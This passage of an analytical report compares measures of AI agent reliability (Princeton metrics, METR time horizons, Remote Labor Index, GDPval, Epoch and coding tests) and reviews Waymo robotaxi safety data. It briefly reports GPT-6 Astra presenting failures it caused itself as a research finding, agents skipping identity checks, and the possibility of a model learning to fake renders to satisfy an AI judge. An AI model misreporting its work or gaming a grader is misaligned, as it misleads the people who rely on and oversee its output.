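Two other measures, *pass@k* and *pass^k*, express the same problem in terms closer to a firm's needs. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

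pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Another agent might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. It would have the same average accuracy, but its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%. A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works benefits from a high pass@5, while a retailer that sends out every refund the agent approves needs a high pass^5.

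Princeton found a substantial gap between the two measures for every model. The study's scores imply that the most accurate agent, which completed 80% of tasks, would succeed at least once in two attempts on about 85% of tasks and both times on about 75%. For the agent with the lowest outcome consistency, which completed half of its tasks, the figures would be about 64% and 36%.

### What improved and what did not

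Calibration improved most. Scores range from 0.36 for the least accurate agent to 0.93 for the agent with the highest overall reliability.

A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to pick out its own mistakes. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk could not use its confidence to decide which refunds to check. That requires discrimination, measured as the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, and none of the 15 scored above 0.75. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models are worse than older ones. A firm that plans to send doubtful cases to a person can't assume that a more accurate model will be better at identifying them.

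Agents have become much better at following rules. The least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, and the most accurate broke none in 99%. An agent can break a rule and still get the right result, so measuring rule-following reveals problems that measuring accuracy doesn't. For example, an airline agent might correctly change a booking but skip the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller was the real passenger, but a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed the booking the same way.

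Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in the airline tests. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker's scores, the median agent's violations averaged slightly worse than "medium".

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing time varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

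Agents handled technical faults better than ordinary rewording. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 84% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded its instructions. A firm that tests an agent on a single wording of each request will probably overestimate how well it serves customers, who phrase the same request in different ways.

### Weaknesses of the study

With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models on τ-bench may be due to chance. If an agent always passes some of the tasks and always fails the others, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Rare failures are also hard to detect with so few tasks. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules on any of the 26 could still break one on up to 11% of similar tasks.

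The tests contained errors. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. On the full set, the faulty answer key had made some agents look overconfident when they were right. In GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file stored with the task or on public websites. A missing piece of software also made them fail every task that included a certain type of spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems for the final version.

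The choice of agent software could also affect the results. The researchers used one set-up for each benchmark and have not yet tested commercial coding agents such as Claude Code. They could not turn off randomness in reasoning models, which may make those models look less consistent than older ones. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models. An AI judge scored safety, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable.

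The way the metrics are combined also flattens the trend. A third of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer waiting for a refund. Most agents, including weak ones, already scored close to 1 for handling faults, so that score had little room to rise.

The predictability score has the opposite problem, because it rises with accuracy. It is a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reported its overall accuracy, *a*, as its confidence would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, slightly less than it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence every time.

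Critics could go further and argue that high enough accuracy makes the other metrics unnecessary. An agent that is right 99% of the time, for example, must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They argue that in high-stakes autonomous work, unpredictable failures stop mattering only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%.

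Their reply is strongest where a single error can do great harm. At 99% accuracy, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day gets ten wrong, and nobody knows which ten. In the earlier refund example, the retailer would not need 99.9% accuracy to do without a reviewer. Fewer than about eight errors a day would be enough, provided that none was a $100,000 mistake.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

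Time horizons have grown quickly. METR puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and at five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward, compared with every 131 days over the whole period since 2023.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

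The best models then outgrew the test, and in November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

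In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the new kind of test and was not surprised by the results.

Training methods may explain the difference, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. But two tasks related to AI research are weak evidence about judgment in other work, such as settling insurance claims.

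### From test tasks to ordinary work

An agent with a 12-hour horizon may not be able to replace a professional for 12 hours. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the job. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on its standard ones, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

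*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

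The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on an index that combines many benchmarks into estimated time horizons. METR did not measure it directly, so some of the gap may be an error in the conversion. Naam also responds to the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of requests of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But Naam's conclusion that real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks agrees with METR's results on messy work.

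### How precise are the time horizons?

METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them. If two of its 228 tasks were broken, a perfect agent would appear to be about 99% reliable. METR would also have to add very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for.

A METR analysis from March 2026 found that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty in the published figures than reasonable changes to the statistical method do. About 230 tasks had to cover work that takes humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours.

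In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve with the same shape for every model, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress on METR's chart less impressive and the later progress more impressive. An 80% horizon in that flat range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes, is also a poor guide to the model's reliability. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

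The human times are another weak point. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a November 2026 check, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. METR also leaves people who failed a task out of its averages. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, the tasks counted as longer and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

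The doubling time hardly changed in any of these calculations, but ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional's, and the measured growth rate could be wrong.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The two groups measure different things, so both can be right. Princeton looks at how agents behave on a fixed set of tasks. METR estimates how long a task can get before an agent's success rate drops to 50% or 80%. An agent can take on much longer tasks while becoming only slightly more dependable on the ones it could already do.

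METR's logistic curve shows how large that difference could be. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, which is roughly what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. If both horizons double, the odds of success on any given task rise by a factor of about 1.5. An agent that completed 90% of a certain kind of task would then complete about 93%, so its failures would fall by only a third. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 90% to 99% would take about two years, if the curve is accurate at such high success rates.

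The results also agree where they overlap. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. By Princeton's formula, its outcome consistency across all tasks of that length would be at least 0.67, within the range Princeton found for its 15 agents.

The researchers disagree about what will happen at higher reliability. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton expect reliability to hold back deployment unless developers work on it directly. Neither group has the data to settle this yet. METR has too few short tasks to measure 99% reliability, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton study still failed a fifth of the time.

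## How much paid work can AI agents finish to a client's standard?

A program can grade most of the tasks that METR and Princeton gave their agents, but a client who commissions a logo or a floor plan has to look at the result and decide whether it is worth paying for. Several research groups have tried to measure how often AI work would pass such an inspection, and their results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, range from 6% to 85%.

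### The Remote Labor Index

The lowest figures come from the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork and include animated advertisements, jewellery designs, data analyses and web games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours.

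An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if most of them think that it is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

In the first round, the best agent, Manus, met the standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the whole set's value. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents' few successes were mainly in sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

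Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement could be about that high by chance because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of it would agree 94% of the time. A second exercise, in which evaluators compared two agents' work on the same project, gives better evidence that they judge consistently. They chose the same one of three possible answers 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and directly contradicted each other in only 6% of cases.

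The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which would probably be harder for agents, and back-end programming, which would probably be easier. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of how much freelance work AI could take over, or of how clients will respond. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* does report that demand for freelancers is already shifting.

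### From six projects to 38

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, based on the 218 projects evaluators had judged before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 21% around the final 15.8%.

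Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions improved too. The original agents could spend up to $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The three newer models could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a critic, reviewing each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a better measure of the model's effect, because their set-ups differed mainly in budget.

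A one-in-six chance of success is worth little to a client if each attempt is expensive. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer whenever the result is unacceptable. If the model does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, the client avoids an average of $100 a project in freelancer fees (15.8% of $633). The client saves money overall only if the model's fee and the time spent checking cost less than that. Fable 5's budget limit was $150 a project, although it will have spent less on many.

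The client would do much better by giving the model only the projects it is likely to finish. A project's length does not help identify them, because success rates on the index stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's time horizons therefore do not fit this work. There were so few successes, though, that a modest decline with length could have gone unnoticed. Skilled people can transcribe music or playtest a real-time game fairly quickly, but current models cannot do either well. The same models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

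Fable 5 led the leaderboard in late July, but stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the new model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5. Its lead on another test, Agents' Last Exam, was smaller, at 59.3% to 48.7%. The best current model's automation rate is therefore probably above 15.8%, but these tests differ too much from the index to show by how much.

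### When the judge is also an AI

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could open each project's files in the appropriate software and decide whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its acceptance rate for four earlier models' work was about the same as the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

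| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, people would have rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use such a judge to find out which of two models is better. But a firm that let it approve deliveries would mostly send out bad work.

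For example, one client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst.

The critic agent seems to have had the same weakness. The researchers set budgets large enough for most projects to finish, so the critic must have approved a lot of work that people then rejected. The Center found that the critic improved the results, but AI reviewers of this standard are far from replacing human ones.

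### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval covers more conventional office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, which span 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* had reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

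Work that loses a comparison may still be usable, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. The experts rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. This includes the roughly 3% they rated as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Most of the other losses were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. In 23% of all the losses, the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

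GPT-5 beat the professional on about 39% of tasks. If it lost nearly all the rest, roughly 18% of its work was unfit for use, including just under 2% (about one task in 55) that was catastrophic. Its success rate was therefore 39% if the work had to match an expert's, or 82% if it only had to be usable. Neither figure measures the rate of catastrophic failures, which would be the deciding figure for many firms. GPT-5.5 loses far less often, but its score does not measure how bad its remaining losses are.

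In the study, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the expert. When the expert reviewed its work and redid whatever fell short, the process was only 1.12 times faster than the expert working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, it was slower. At GPT-5.5's score and the same review time, the process would be about 2.4 times faster. Even with a perfect model, it would be only 3.7 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

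Mertens and colleagues used a lower standard, "minimally sufficient quality." Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. Among tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded on roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will meet this standard on most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Even at 97%, the 3% error rate would be more than three times the 0.83% at which the retailer in the refund example could do without a reviewer.

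### A company's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. None of the work produced in the test was good enough to accept without revision.

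A model that meets most of a job's requirements can still be far from finishing it. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and the easy ones may account for much of the 65%.

Some of the errors were also hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read only the report.

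Epoch removed one task from the test, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models can do keeps the test useful for measuring progress on the rest, but it makes the average score a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

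Code that passes automatic tests may still be rejected by the people who maintain the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed changes by agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, would mean about 30% of changes were ready to merge. METR cautions that, unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

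Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write the scoring criteria for each task in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Some criteria are blocking, meaning that failing them would stop a maintainer from accepting the change (Cognition, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and every other change gets a weighted score for quality. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

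These scores set a minimum for the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Since no change can score above 100%, an average of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts had no blocking fault. Epoch's higher figure of 65% came from tasks on which every result needed more work.

Larger tasks and stricter criteria also widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. On the previous version of the test, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%. On the new version, where the reference solutions change 67% more files on average, SWE-2's score fell to 23.9%.

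### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

| Test | Typical human time | Who judges | What the score counts | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | Trained evaluators | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% |
| GDPval | 7 hours (mean) | Experts in the occupation | Wins and ties against a professional | 84.9% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 1.5 hours | Experienced workers | Tasks done to a minimally sufficient standard | Over 70% |
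| Epoch AI's tasks | Not stated | Epoch AI, by its staff standards | Requirements met | 65% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Not stated | Maintainers' criteria | Quality, or zero for a blocking fault | 45.5% |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Task length does not appear to be the main reason for the difference, because GPT-5.5 did not do far better on the index's short projects than on its long ones. Length could still explain some of it, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

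The kind of work is a better explanation. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The index has more 3D modelling, video and architecture work, where agents have to look at or operate what they made to find their mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures in the index's first round to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development.

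The judges also worked differently. GDPval's experts took over an hour on average for each comparison and were not told which work came from a model, although they could sometimes guess from its style. The index's evaluators took 11 minutes and knew which version was the professional's, which may have made them stricter. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Inconsistent judging pulls scores towards 50%, which would have raised the scores of the weaker early models and slightly lowered GPT-5.5's.

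Familiarity with GDPval's tasks may also have helped GPT-5.5. OpenAI has published the prompts and files for a 220-task subset, so developers can practise on them, whereas the index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

The most important difference between these tests and ordinary jobs is that employees have to gather some of the context themselves. GDPval and the index both provide everything the worker needs. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Epoch's tasks do require models to gather some of the context. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) concludes that models will become more useful as they improve on tests of economically valuable work, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation.

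### Is open-ended work falling further behind?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in their November 2026 essay on responses to AI, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra fit that description. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, it scored 50.0%, only slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 47.4%. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment.

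A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning depends on good automatic checks. For example, a model trained to score well with the Center for AI Safety's judge might learn to fake its renders.

Mertens and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They found that performance rose steadily across many kinds of text work, as judged by people who do that work, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. Particular weaknesses can also shrink quickly. On a test of reading printed sheet music, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84.

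Whether the gap is growing depends partly on the measure. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, and a mathematics score already near 100% can't rise that fast. But the failure rate matters more for unsupervised work, and on the index it fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%, while GPT-6 Astra cut failures on FrontierMath's hardest tier by a factor of seven in one release. Progress on GDPval, which also has no answer key, falls in between, with the best model's losses dropping from 52.4% to 15.1% by April 2026. The lack of an answer key therefore can't fully explain why some work lags, since AI has improved much faster at producing office documents than 3D models and video.

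## What does driverless driving show?

Driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, already do paid work without anyone approving each decision, whereas a person inspected every result in the tests of freelance and office work. Robotaxis' mistakes can kill people. Their developers have spent longer than anyone else trying to get from an impressive demonstration of machine learning to a system that does a dangerous job alone.

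### From research project to taxi service

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024.

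Waymo's ridership grew fast once the service worked. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo had passed half a million a week by May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), and was still above that level in November.

Robotaxis have spread much more slowly than forecast. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that Tesla would have more than a million on the road the next year. About 8,000 were in commercial service worldwide at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). A forecast based on a working service was also too high. eWeek extrapolated from Waymo's 25-fold growth in the two years to April 2025 and projected a million rides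 a week by early 2026, but Waymo was giving about 400,000 a week that February.

Two of Waymo's rivals each gave up after a single serious crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recount that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash to regulators and took its driverless cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had not published enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate its overall crash rate, which may have been better or worse than a human driver's.

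### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo publishes its crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares them with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
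| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where the company's cars have driven few miles. Within each county, they weight each district by its share of Waymo's driving, because denser districts have more crashes per mile.

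This matching by place makes a large difference. People have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco that Waymo serves, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because people crash more in San Francisco.

The researchers also adjust the human injury rate upward, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison still shows an 82% reduction without any adjustment, which suggests that the result does not depend on the adjustment.

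The comparison with human drivers still has limits. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data cannot be split by time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and no public data allows a comparison with taxi drivers. None of the cities gets much snow.

Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride, including the miles they travel empty. One injury crash per 1.5 million miles is therefore about one per 150,000 rides, which is slightly better than five nines (99.999% of rides without an injury crash). Rabanser and colleagues put the requirement for high-stakes autonomous work at three to five nines, so on this measure a learning system has already met it in one dangerous job. The measure doesn't count mistakes that hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

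### What other studies find

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS and elsewhere built their own comparison from the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those reports include minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police after 22% of them, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver.

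Driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

But in San Francisco, IIHS reports a reduction of only 35%. The study counted minor crashes as well as injuries, and its human figures covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If people crash less often per mile in the suburbs, Waymo would look worse than it would in a comparison on the same streets. The gap between 35% and 90% shows how much a safety claim can depend on the benchmark, even when both comparisons favour Waymo.

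Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving, because there was nobody inside to hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the airbag results, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo's remaining crashes are increasingly other people's mistakes, such as hitting the Waymo from behind, which better software can do only so much to prevent. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Waymo's newer data contains 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, nearly half of its total. It contains only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404.

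Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because a liability insurer pays for damage its customer is responsible for. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared only with people driving recent car models. Waymo employees helped write the study, so the IIHS work is more independent.

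### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated the required distance in 2016, and Waymo has almost covered it, but their figure assumed no deaths along the way.

In Teoh and colleagues' data, human-driven vehicles had about one fatal crash every 45 million miles on comparable roads, or about six in 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. But a fleet that averaged six fatal crashes would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the published numbers are consistent with an ordinary human fatal crash rate. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with Waymo's three or so, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

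Simulation offers indirect evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than miles driven on real roads because Waymo built both the software and the simulation.

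### Construction zones, school buses and floods

The cars' worst recent failures happened on freeways, which the safety comparison leaves out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents in spring 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

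Five of the Phoenix incidents also happened on one day, so 12 of the 13 happened on two days. This is common-mode failure, because every Waymo car runs much the same software.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated its software and resumed on 25 June. Eleven more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, which was in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US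 freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator acted anyway, because the same dangerous mistake had recurred after a fix. Its decision did not depend on how often human drivers enter closed lanes, and without a count of Waymo's freeway miles, nobody outside the company could have compared the two rates.

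Both recalls Waymo filed in November covered its fleet of 4,488 cars. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy for a robotaxi is usually new software. The recall over closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer, and then had a collision. Waymo had already updated the software to fix this.

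Waymo's cars had similar trouble with school buses. They would stop for a bus with flashing red lights but sometimes set off again before the lights went out. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026), so a later change may have worked.

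NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. Waymo changed its maps and limited driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

A child who knows the rule about school buses can apply it to any bus, but the cars' software still got some cases wrong after engineers had worked on that rule. Such failures are rare enough, and the cars generally cautious enough, that injuries remain far less common than with human drivers.

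### How Waymo made the cars reliable

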